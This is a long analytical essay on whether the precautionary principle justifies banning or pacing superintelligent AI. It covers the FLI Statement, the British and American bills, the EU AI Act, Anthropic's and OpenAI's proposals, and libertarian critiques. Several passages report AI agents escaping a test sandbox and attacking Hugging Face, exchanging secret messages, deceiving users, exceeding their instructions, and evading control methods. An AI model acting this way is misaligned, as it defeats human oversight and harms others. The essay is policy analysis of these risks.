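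The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that had organised the letter, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until two conditions hold: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

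The letter asked for a pause measured in months, but the Statement sets conditions instead of a date, so developers bear the burden of proof. Nobody may build superintelligence until someone meets those conditions, so developers would notice little difference from a ban, although Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

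The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of the Americans surveyed thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because people who dislike the present state may want anything from mild regulation to a complete ban. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of support for the Statement.

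### The argument in four steps

Two of the fullest versions of the argument appeared in 2026. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote one for the magazine Persuasion. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote the other, RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, for a London defence think tank. Their reasoning, with the Statement's condition about safety added as the last step, is roughly this:

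1. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction.
2. Nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people.
3. If control fails, nobody can undo the harm.
4. Developers should therefore have to show that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it.

Extinction meets the harm condition of every version of the precautionary principle, but the versions differ over how much evidence they require. Browne relies on testimony, mainly from Hinton and Bengio, and notes that the heads of the leading AI companies have also acknowledged the risk. This would probably satisfy the European Commission's guidelines, under which a credible minority view among scientists can be enough. The company heads' warnings carry some weight because they seem to go against their interests, although a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also be good publicity. Testimony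 that extinction is possible does not show how likely it is, and anyone who relies on a weak version of the principle needs at least a rough idea of that likelihood before asking for something as drastic as a ban.

On control, Miotti argues that engineers grow an AI system from enormous quantities of data rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and that even they cannot follow its internal workings. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Miotti thinks research on making AI do what people want is falling further behind research on making it more capable.

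Browne compares this with the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. According to Browne, AI researchers are now telling governments the opposite, because they see no technical way to control a system more intelligent than themselves.

The comparison is good, but "the opposite" is too strong, because the opposite of a negligible risk is a large one, and Browne's evidence shows only that nobody has measured the risk. That is enough under a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires the developer to prove safety. A weak version also requires some evidence that an uncontrolled system would do harm. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, predicted in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system built with anything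 like today's methods would resist being shut down, improve itself and copy itself.

Some advocates avoid the question of whether superintelligence can be controlled by making loss of control part of the definition. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". By that definition, no research discovery could ever make superintelligence controllable. But a developer could reply that the very capable system he was building was not superintelligence, because people could control it. The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This leaves open whether people can control it, as the definition must if scientists are ever to agree that such a system is safe.

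The claim that the harm is irreversible does not need to be strong, since Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm already covers it. Browne thinks people have avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly through luck and should not expect the same luck with a technology they do not control.

Miotti adds that the chance to impose a ban, once lost, may also be impossible to recover. Building the most advanced AI now takes specialised chips and huge data centres, which governments can find. As methods improve and chips become more efficient, he thinks it might be possible within a few years to build superintelligence with so little equipment that nobody would notice. A government that waited for better evidence before imposing a ban could then be too late to impose one. This is a serious argument against waiting, although the same trend would also make an existing ban harder to enforce.

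The last step of the argument needs something close to the strong version. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar, who sponsored the American bill in the House of Representatives, said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. But even a drug company may make its drug and give it to a few volunteers before proving it safe. Under the Statement, a developer would have to convince most scientists before building the system.

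A much heavier burden of proof than the one on medicines may still be fair, because superintelligence could kill everyone and a bad drug would not. An advocate could take a much more modest position than the Wingspread Statement's and require developers to prove only that superintelligence would not cause extinction. The argument would be that wrongly allowing superintelligence would be fatal, while wrongly forbidding it would only delay its benefits. This fails only if the delay could also be fatal.

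### The British and American bills

Sobel introduced his bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September 2026. Miotti called it the first bill in the world to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, makes it a crime to deploy or operate superintelligence, or to develop it intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so.

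The draft also covers AI systems well short of superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills", each performed without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Work designed to materially improve an AI system in any of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, as does work on AI systems that do AI research largely by themselves.

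Under the draft, a developer who had intentionally worked towards superintelligence could not argue as a defence that the work was meant to produce benefits or followed the industry's voluntary safety code. In this respect the draft resembles Clarke's description of the strong version of the precautionary principle, in which an activity's benefits do not matter.

In another respect it is closer to the Commission's guidelines. Before a minister could tell developers how to avoid improving the precursor skills, he would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment", which he would then have to review at least every six months. He would have to explain how the danger might arise, how each measure would reduce it, and why the measures went no further than the danger required. This is sensible, and it resembles Steel's efficiency requirement. But the minister would not have to estimate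 what benefits the measures might destroy, and the assessment would not cover the ban itself.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it, though ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. It is also a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them. Still, Miotti says more than 70 parliamentarians from different parties have urged the prime minister to adopt it.

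In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced their legislation on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued with the announcement, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have included systems already on sale. The later definition, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

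The American bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The table compares the two bills with the Statement.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | American bill |
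|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other AI restricted | None | Material improvements in precursor skills; automated AI research | Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics"; a pause on advanced AI |
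| Longest prison sentence | None | Life | 20 years |
| What ends the ban | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nothing in the bill | Nothing in the bill |

Both versions of the American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January. The president could still veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", although he was using the word to mean AI in general.

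### Whether a narrow ban escapes Clarke's dilemma

Clarke was discussing whole fields of research when he argued that the precautionary principle is either contradictory or too weak to justify a halt. Miotti wants other AI development to continue and calls it vital for defence, science and the economy. The Statement's signatories also want AI tools for medicine, energy and education.

A narrower ban is much easier to justify under a weak precautionary principle, which requires a government to weigh what the ban gives up. Suppose that all future AI is worth 100 if nothing goes wrong, that 80 of this comes from systems short of superintelligence, and that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, valued at -1,000. Banning all AI then has the better expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 9 per cent. Banning only superintelligence gives up 20 instead of 100, so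 a chance above about 2 per cent is enough. These numbers are invented, but a smaller chance of catastrophe is always enough to justify a narrower ban, provided it works equally well.

Limiting the ban to superintelligence helps less if the precautionary principle is strong, because the ban might still remove the only defence against a pandemic. But if other AI development continues, an opponent of the ban has to claim that only superintelligence could have found a vaccine in time, which is a much more specific fear and harder to support with evidence. A principle with a plausibility threshold might well exclude that fear, but a strong version without one would still forbid both superintelligence and the ban.

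Some supporters of a ban think superintelligence offers very little that people need. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Statement, called it "completely unnecessary". If he is right, the case meets Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up. But Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the American bill, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". A supporter who believes it could go extremely right has to argue from the probabilities instead.

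All of this assumes that a law can stop superintelligence and leave other AI alone, which neither bill quite does. The "precursor characteristics" in the American bill include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. The objection seems fair, since the sponsors justified their bill partly with incidents in which existing AI agents had escaped their restrictions and exchanged secret messages (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The think tank ITIF (2026) went further and treated the proposal as a ban on advances in AI generally, which would sacrifice medical and scientific progress.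 Casar denied that the bill would pause all AI and said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

The British draft has a similar difficulty. Suppose a company improves a system that finds and repairs flaws in software. The system will probably get better at exploiting those flaws too, and if it can do so without human direction, it has improved in a precursor skill. Under the draft, a court would then presume that there was a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. It would still have to find that the company had ignored that risk, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable developer would not have. Companies might reasonably abandon useful work rather than risk prosecution.

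The drafters had a good reason to go this far. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late if the system could already resist its makers, so the law has to stop development earlier. But that would also restrict useful AI. If restrictions on precursors destroyed another 30 of the 80 in the example above, the total loss would be 50, and the chance of catastrophe needed to justify the ban would rise from about 2 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. The ban might still be worth having, but its supporters cannot assume that it leaves the benefits of ordinary AI untouched. They also need to estimate the danger, not just observe that nobody has proved the technology safe.

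### Whether scientists could ever agree that superintelligence is safe

The Statement's condition about safety would be hard to meet, because scientists usually reach agreement by testing things, and nobody could test a superintelligent system under the ban. If they cannot agree without such a test, the ban is permanent, even though it is written as conditional.

Browne's example shows that a test is not always necessary. The physicists of 1945 satisfied themselves that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere before anyone had exploded one. But they could work from known physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a very capable system will behave. In his contribution to the Statement's launch, Bengio in effect asks for one, since he wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through flawed aims or misuse.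 If researchers could prove this of a design, they would not need to build the system to find out whether it was safe.

They could also learn from weaker systems. In a House of Lords debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) records, one speaker cited Baroness Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation as a precedent for setting a limit in advance. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt also mentions Britain's early standards for in vitro fertilisation and supports a moratorium until there is scientific consensus.

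The embryo rule let scientists work up to a limit counted in days. Research on AI below the level of superintelligence could similarly continue, but nobody can measure how far a system is from that level nearly as confidently. A method that controls one system may also fail on a more capable one that can recognise the method and get round it. Some scientists would accept ten successful generations of control as evidence about the eleventh, and others would not. The Commission let a credible minority start a precaution. If "broad consensus" in the Statement means that nearly everyone must agree, such a minority could also keep a precaution in force indefinitely.

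If scientists have no chance of meeting the condition, the ban has no option value, and its supporters have to defend it as permanent. They could argue, as Harari does, that people do not need superintelligence, but they could no longer present the ban as a way of waiting for better evidence.

A condition that gave scientists a fair chance of meeting it would have to specify the tests, who judges them, and what share of experts must be satisfied. The Statement is a few lines long and can hardly be expected to include these details, but a bill could.

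Neither the American bill nor the British draft includes a clause for lifting its ban on superintelligence. The pause in the American bill ends when the new department has its safety rules and reviews in place, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent unless Congress passes another law to lift it. The British draft defines superintelligence by what a system is able to do, so a system that could overpower the government would remain illegal even if scientists had proved that it never would. A court judging whether a developer had been reckless would have to disregard any precautions meant to manage a superintelligent system rather than to avoid building one.

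The British draft might prevent some of the research that a consensus would require. Safety researchers sometimes need a capable system to find out whether their controls hold. If they deliberately made a system better at breaking into computers to test those controls, they might commit the offence of facilitating superintelligence, and the draft does not accept the defence that the work was an adjunct to other research. Parliament could exempt such work, and it could repeal the ban if scientists became convinced, but restricting the relevant experiments makes a consensus less likely.

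The Statement's other condition, strong public buy-in, does not come from the precautionary principle. People might refuse superintelligence even if every scientist considered it safe, because it would take their jobs or leave them with less say in how they live. That is a respectable reason for a ban in a democracy, but it is separate from the danger of extinction, much as European consumers' distaste for hormones in beef was separate from the danger to their health. The institute polled only Americans, and the Statement does not specify whether people in other countries would also have to consent.

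## The case for precaution without a ban

The British and American bills would forbid a technology whose danger nobody has measured. Many other people who want governments to act before there is proof would instead require safety measures, slow development down, or demand evidence of safety at each stage. They have to explain why the reasons for acting early do not also justify a ban.

### Acting on a danger nobody can measure

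In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that if a technology might do enormous harm to the public, and most researchers in the field think it is very dangerous, a government agency should not wait to learn exactly how likely the harm is before it acts. He argues that AI is such a technology. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics, whose risks they can only estimate, though he admits that the risks of AI are even more uncertain.

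Tokson was answering the computer scientists who write *AI Snake Oil*. They had argued that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI because nothing like it has ever happened. Tokson thinks the first claim would invalidate many existing laws. To answer the second, he divides extinction into three steps, so that anyone can estimate the probability of each and multiply them: someone builds an AI more capable than people, its aims conflict with theirs, and it destroys them. Each step has some relevant history. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system meant to sort data quickly found that the quickest way was to delete it. And since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

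The result will be rough. Probabilities of 50, 20 and 20 per cent for the steps give a 2 per cent chance of extinction, while 80, 50 and 50 per cent give a 20 per cent chance. Tokson doesn't need a more precise figure, because even a 2 per cent chance would justify a good deal of regulation. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Tokson had a mild remedy in mind. He called California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, "a small step in the right direction". (The governor vetoed it later that month.) But he defends regulation by appealing to maximin, and a legislator who followed maximin would not stop at basic safety requirements, since they leave extinction possible. She would choose a ban unless its worst case was equally bad. Tokson offers a better defence of moderation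 when he concedes in passing that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it prevented probably outweighed the harms. On this view, uncertainty does not justify waiting, but the legislator still has to weigh each measure.

### Two mistakes and their costs

A regulator deciding whether to restrict an AI system can err by restricting a safe system or allowing a dangerous one. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) uses signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, to work out how much evidence of danger the regulator should require.

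She begins by choosing a particular restriction to consider, because a total ban and a limit on who may use the system have very different costs. She then estimates how much worse it would be to restrict a safe system than to allow it, and how much worse to allow a dangerous system than to restrict it. She also needs a starting estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous. Together these give a threshold, K:

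K = (probability it is safe ÷ probability it is dangerous) × (extra cost of restricting a safe system ÷ extra cost of allowing a dangerous one)

Finally, she tests the system and estimates how many times more likely the results would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe. If that ratio is above K, she should restrict the system.

For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. Restricting a safe system causes a loss of 10, allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 1,000, and correct decisions cause no loss. K is then 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. The regulator should restrict the system unless the results are at least 11 times more likely if it is safe than if it is dangerous. If allowing a dangerous system caused a loss of only 50, K would be 1.8, and the regulator would need some evidence of danger to restrict it.

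A test can produce such reassuring results only if it distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones well enough. Kaivanto measures this by *d′*, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores around each average. The table applies his formula to the first example, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Quality of the tests (*d′*) | Safe systems she would allow | Dangerous systems she would allow |
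|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost none | almost none |
| 1 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 42% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 76% | 1.1% |

With the worst tests, practically no result would change her mind, so she has no reason to wait for one. Kaivanto calls this a red light, which is how he interprets the weak precautionary principle. In his illustrations, the light is red when the chance of a result that would clear the system is below about 0.3 per cent. If K is very high, the light is green, and she should allow the system without waiting. Kaivanto identifies this with a weak form of the "innovation principle", under which officials would assess how each new rule would affect innovation. Industrial companies have promoted the innovation principle in the European Union since 2013. Between the two, the light is amber, and she should wait and monitor because the evidence could still settle the question.

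The model explains why people who distrust the science reach opposite conclusions. If they think tests reveal nothing, *d′* is zero and there is no amber light. Those who put K below 1 want to shut down AI development, and those who put it above 1 want no restrictions.

Kaivanto's approach also deals sensibly with the dangers a restriction creates. It adds their expected cost to the cost of restricting, whether or not the system is safe. If the restriction in the example created a danger with an expected cost of 200, K would rise from 0.09 to about 2.4, and the regulator would need evidence that the system was dangerous before restricting it. If the expected cost reached 1,000, no evidence could justify the restriction. A pandemic that only a superintelligent system could stop would count against a ban, but only in proportion to the pandemic's probability. Farber's rule leaves out that probability.

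The model can also favour strict measures. If allowing a dangerous system cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, a regulator with the best tests in the table would allow only about 5 per cent of safe systems. Kaivanto requires every cost to be finite, so the model can't represent the view that extinction is infinitely bad. Where several restrictions get a red light, he would compare their costs and benefits to choose among them. This is close to the expected-loss rule Majone recommended, and it has the same weakness in a dispute about superintelligence, because the two sides disagree most about the numbers the regulator must enter.

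### Learning the numbers in a sandbox

Trying a product on a small scale can produce better numbers. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a new product on real customers under supervision, usually for about six months, and may suspend some of the ordinary rules. An American financial regulator began a forerunner in 2012, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the name in 2016. Kaivanto cites a database that listed 142 open sandboxes by 2024, most of them not specifically for AI. In May 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices.

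The limits on time and scale reduce the harm from mistakenly allowing a dangerous product. A faulty diagnostic system in three hospitals harms far fewer people than the same system in every hospital, so a product that would get a red light for general sale may get an amber one in the sandbox. By the end of the trial, the regulator knows more about the consequences of both mistakes, and the company may have made the product safer.

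Kaivanto argues that this works for particular applications of a general-purpose AI model but not for the model itself. A hospital can test one use of a model, but the model's other uses are too varied for any one trial to cover. If the danger is that a system will escape human control, the sandbox also limits the damage only while the system stays inside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models. This referred to software sandboxes, but a legal sandbox for such a model would depend on the same software barriers.

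### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also provides for sandboxes. As adopted, it gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one in operation. But sandboxes are a small part of the Act, which sets different rules for uses of AI and for the models behind them.

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them serious harm, and sets strict requirements for others, such as choosing whom to hire. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document how they work. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. This category normally includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold at which the American bill would pause development. The Act does not prohibit any line of research, and it exempts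 AI built solely for scientific research. A company that meets these requirements may train a more capable model than any before it.

The bans have the least to do with scientific uncertainty of any part of the Act, though they look the most precautionary. Legislators banned social scoring because they understood what it does to people and objected to it, not because it might turn out to be harmful. The duties on the largest models are closer to the precautionary principle, because they apply before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. These duties are weak, however, since providers don't need official approval before release.

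The rest is ordinary risk regulation, in which officials identify the harms a product may do, require the seller to reduce them and let the product onto the market. Kaivanto notes that the innovation principle guided the Act's development. *Regulating AI*, a study of American state policy by Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), reports two criticisms of such regulation, that it assumes people will inevitably adopt the technology and that it can hide the harms that are hardest to quantify. Both apply to superintelligence, because a law that covers only how to sell a system safely doesn't address whether anyone should build it, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of extinction.

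### Pacing and safety cases

In September 2026, the two leading American AI companies made proposals that apply to development as well as sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand them. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

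Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

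Amodei's main argument is a version of Sunstein's point about option value, that a delay is worthwhile if people learn something from it. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. But he believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

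In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Models could not go ahead if they passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not specify the levels.

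These rules divide the burden of proof between regulators and developers. To block a model, a regulator must find that the risk is unacceptable, but the waiting period applies even if nobody has found anything wrong. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer must meet the safety standards before continuing.

OpenAI went further in principle on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks like those other safety-critical industries require. The company admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*,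 on a Chinese financial news site, a second employee must write a report looking for flaws in each safety case. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread Statement does, but the developer's own executives decide whether the proof is good enough. OpenAI did not propose to give governments that power. It also called for international technical standards that month, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that these were not meant as licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval. OpenAI was stricter about fully autonomous self-improvement by AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it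 as writing that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". The president of Friends of the Earth also used the phrase "unless and until" to demand proof of safety in 2002.

### Too little or too much

People who want AI development stopped think these measures only delay the catastrophe. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. Anthropic then announced that it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85, reasoning that if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, the waits add up to 84 days.

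By the same arithmetic, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's objection is therefore much stronger against the voluntary measure than against the proposed law. His comparison also assumes that driving slowly doesn't help the driver find the edge, whereas Amodei's whole case is that it does. Häggström is right if researchers learn nothing useful in those months.

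There is also some evidence that companies can slow their releases without slowing the approach to danger. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived users and exceeded its instructions. But the company hoped to train later models from the same base, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so keeping a model from customers would not have prevented it. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's safety cases would be a great improvement if fully carried out, though perhaps still not enough.

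Others object that precaution is already too burdensome. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research. Monitoring the models added about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run them. President Trump rejected a slowdown altogether. Amodei himself takes the harm of delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

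Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. On the very generous assumption that the model would save a million lives a year, and that all its benefits arrive six weeks late, the delay would lead to about 115,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would still be justified if the safety work done in those weeks lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 70,000. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near the 10 per cent that Tokson's experts gave. If the risk is less than 1 in 70,000 to begin with, no amount of safety work could justify the delay.

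## The case against precautionary limits on AI

Amodei thinks the safety gained from a slower pace is worth the lives that may be lost to delay. Other writers think governments should leave a new technology alone unless there is strong evidence that it does serious harm. They argue that people make technologies safe by using them and correcting what goes wrong, so a government that forbids people to use a technology also prevents them from learning how to make it safe.

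### More's proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) sets out ten rules. The first places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, on the grounds that the freedom to innovate is valuable.

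Four of the rules concern procedure. Officials should rely on science and explicit forecasts rather than emotion. They should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities a restriction would destroy. They should listen to everyone affected and keep their methods simple.

Another four rules concern priorities. Known threats come before hypothetical ones, and natural dangers count as much as technological ones. Officials should consider a restriction only if the harm is severe and reasonably likely, and any restriction should be proportionate. They should put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible harms before temporary ones. The last rule requires them to arrange to reconsider each decision once conditions may have changed.

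Under these rules, extinction from superintelligence is an urgent risk because it is lethal and irreversible, but less urgent because it is hypothetical and perhaps distant. Much depends on how likely it is. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent could accept all ten rules and still support a ban, as long as she was willing to argue for that figure.

In "The Perils of Precaution", More (2010) argued that halting an activity "reduces learning and reinforces uncertainty". For example, doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. After a patient died in an American gene therapy trial in 1999, the regulator responded in a way that set the field back by years, when it could have demanded better-informed consent or extra safeguards instead. More included machine intelligence among the technologies he thought the precautionary principle would block.

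### Thierer's permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, called his alternative "permissionless innovation". People may try a new technology without asking anyone, unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. Thierer and Wilt, in *Permissionless Innovation*, turned this into a ten-point checklist for policymakers:

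- Let people experiment by default, and deal with problems after they appear.
- Remove old regulations that keep newcomers out.
- Protect freedom of speech.
- Limit companies' liability when other people misuse their products.
- Rely on existing laws and the courts.
- Give insurers and competitors time to respond.
- Encourage industries to regulate themselves.
- Educate the public, and let social norms adjust.
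- Pass narrow laws for truly hard problems.
- Subject every rule to a strict cost-benefit test, and repeal those that nobody can justify within 18 months to two years.

Thierer's best evidence comes from transport. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he points out that early planes, trains and cars were so dangerous that a strict precautionary principle would have banned them all, and engineers would never have learned from failures how to make them safer. He also warned that if governments base policy on worst cases, the best cases never happen. He later conceded, in Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest.

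### Errors that people can survive

Early plane crashes killed the people on board, but engineers could examine the wreckage and change the next plane. This kind of trial and error would not work if a superintelligent system caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Thierer and Wilt partly accept this. Their rule about hard problems allows legislation where there is potential for "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible harm". They had human cloning and genetic experiments in mind, but extinction caused by AI would also be catastrophic and irreversible. People disagree about whether the danger is clear and immediate. If a system can hide its intentions or improve very quickly, the danger may not become clear until it is too late to pass a law. Requiring all four conditions therefore seems reckless for AI, even if it is reasonable for most technologies.

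Most AI failures are survivable, however, and the argument from learning is strong in those cases. The attack on Hugging Face did real harm, but OpenAI learned from it not to rely on sandboxing alone. Nobody would have learned this if governments had halted all AI research in 2023. More and Thierer therefore have a good argument against banning AI research in general. Their argument against banning the first system that could overpower everyone is much weaker, unless researchers can make that system safe only by building it.

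### Howell on outcomes that nobody can know

Bronwyn Howell argued in two reports for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that regulators had chosen the wrong tools for modern AI.

Howell's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (AEI, 2024) traces the European Union's AI Act to the precautionary principle and compares this approach with the testing of new medicines. Howell thinks the approach could work for older AI, which engineers designed to be precise. But generative models such as ChatGPT produce endlessly varied results, and nobody fully understands the models or the societies in which people use them. She argues that regulators cannot list the possible outcomes beforehand, so general rules based on such a list will not prevent the harms that matter. She recommends regulating particular applications instead.

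*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) developed the argument a month later. Howell accepted that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI. She therefore argued that governments should write rules for specific uses and ensure that victims can get redress. She thought insurance might be more useful than risk management, which requires knowledge that regulators do not have.

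Howell describes ignorance rather than risk. Many defenders of precaution start from the same premise and conclude that people should not proceed. She concludes the opposite because she expects that someone will be able to remedy the harm afterwards. Her reasoning is sensible for an AI system that gives bad medical advice, since the hospital can stop using it and its insurer can compensate the patients.

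Relying on compensation after the harm is much less sensible for a catastrophe than for ordinary accidents. An insurer can pay for a few hundred accidents from the premiums of customers who had none, but it can't pay for a disaster that strikes all its customers at once. More's preference for the common law, under which people pay for the injuries they cause, has the same limit. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it.

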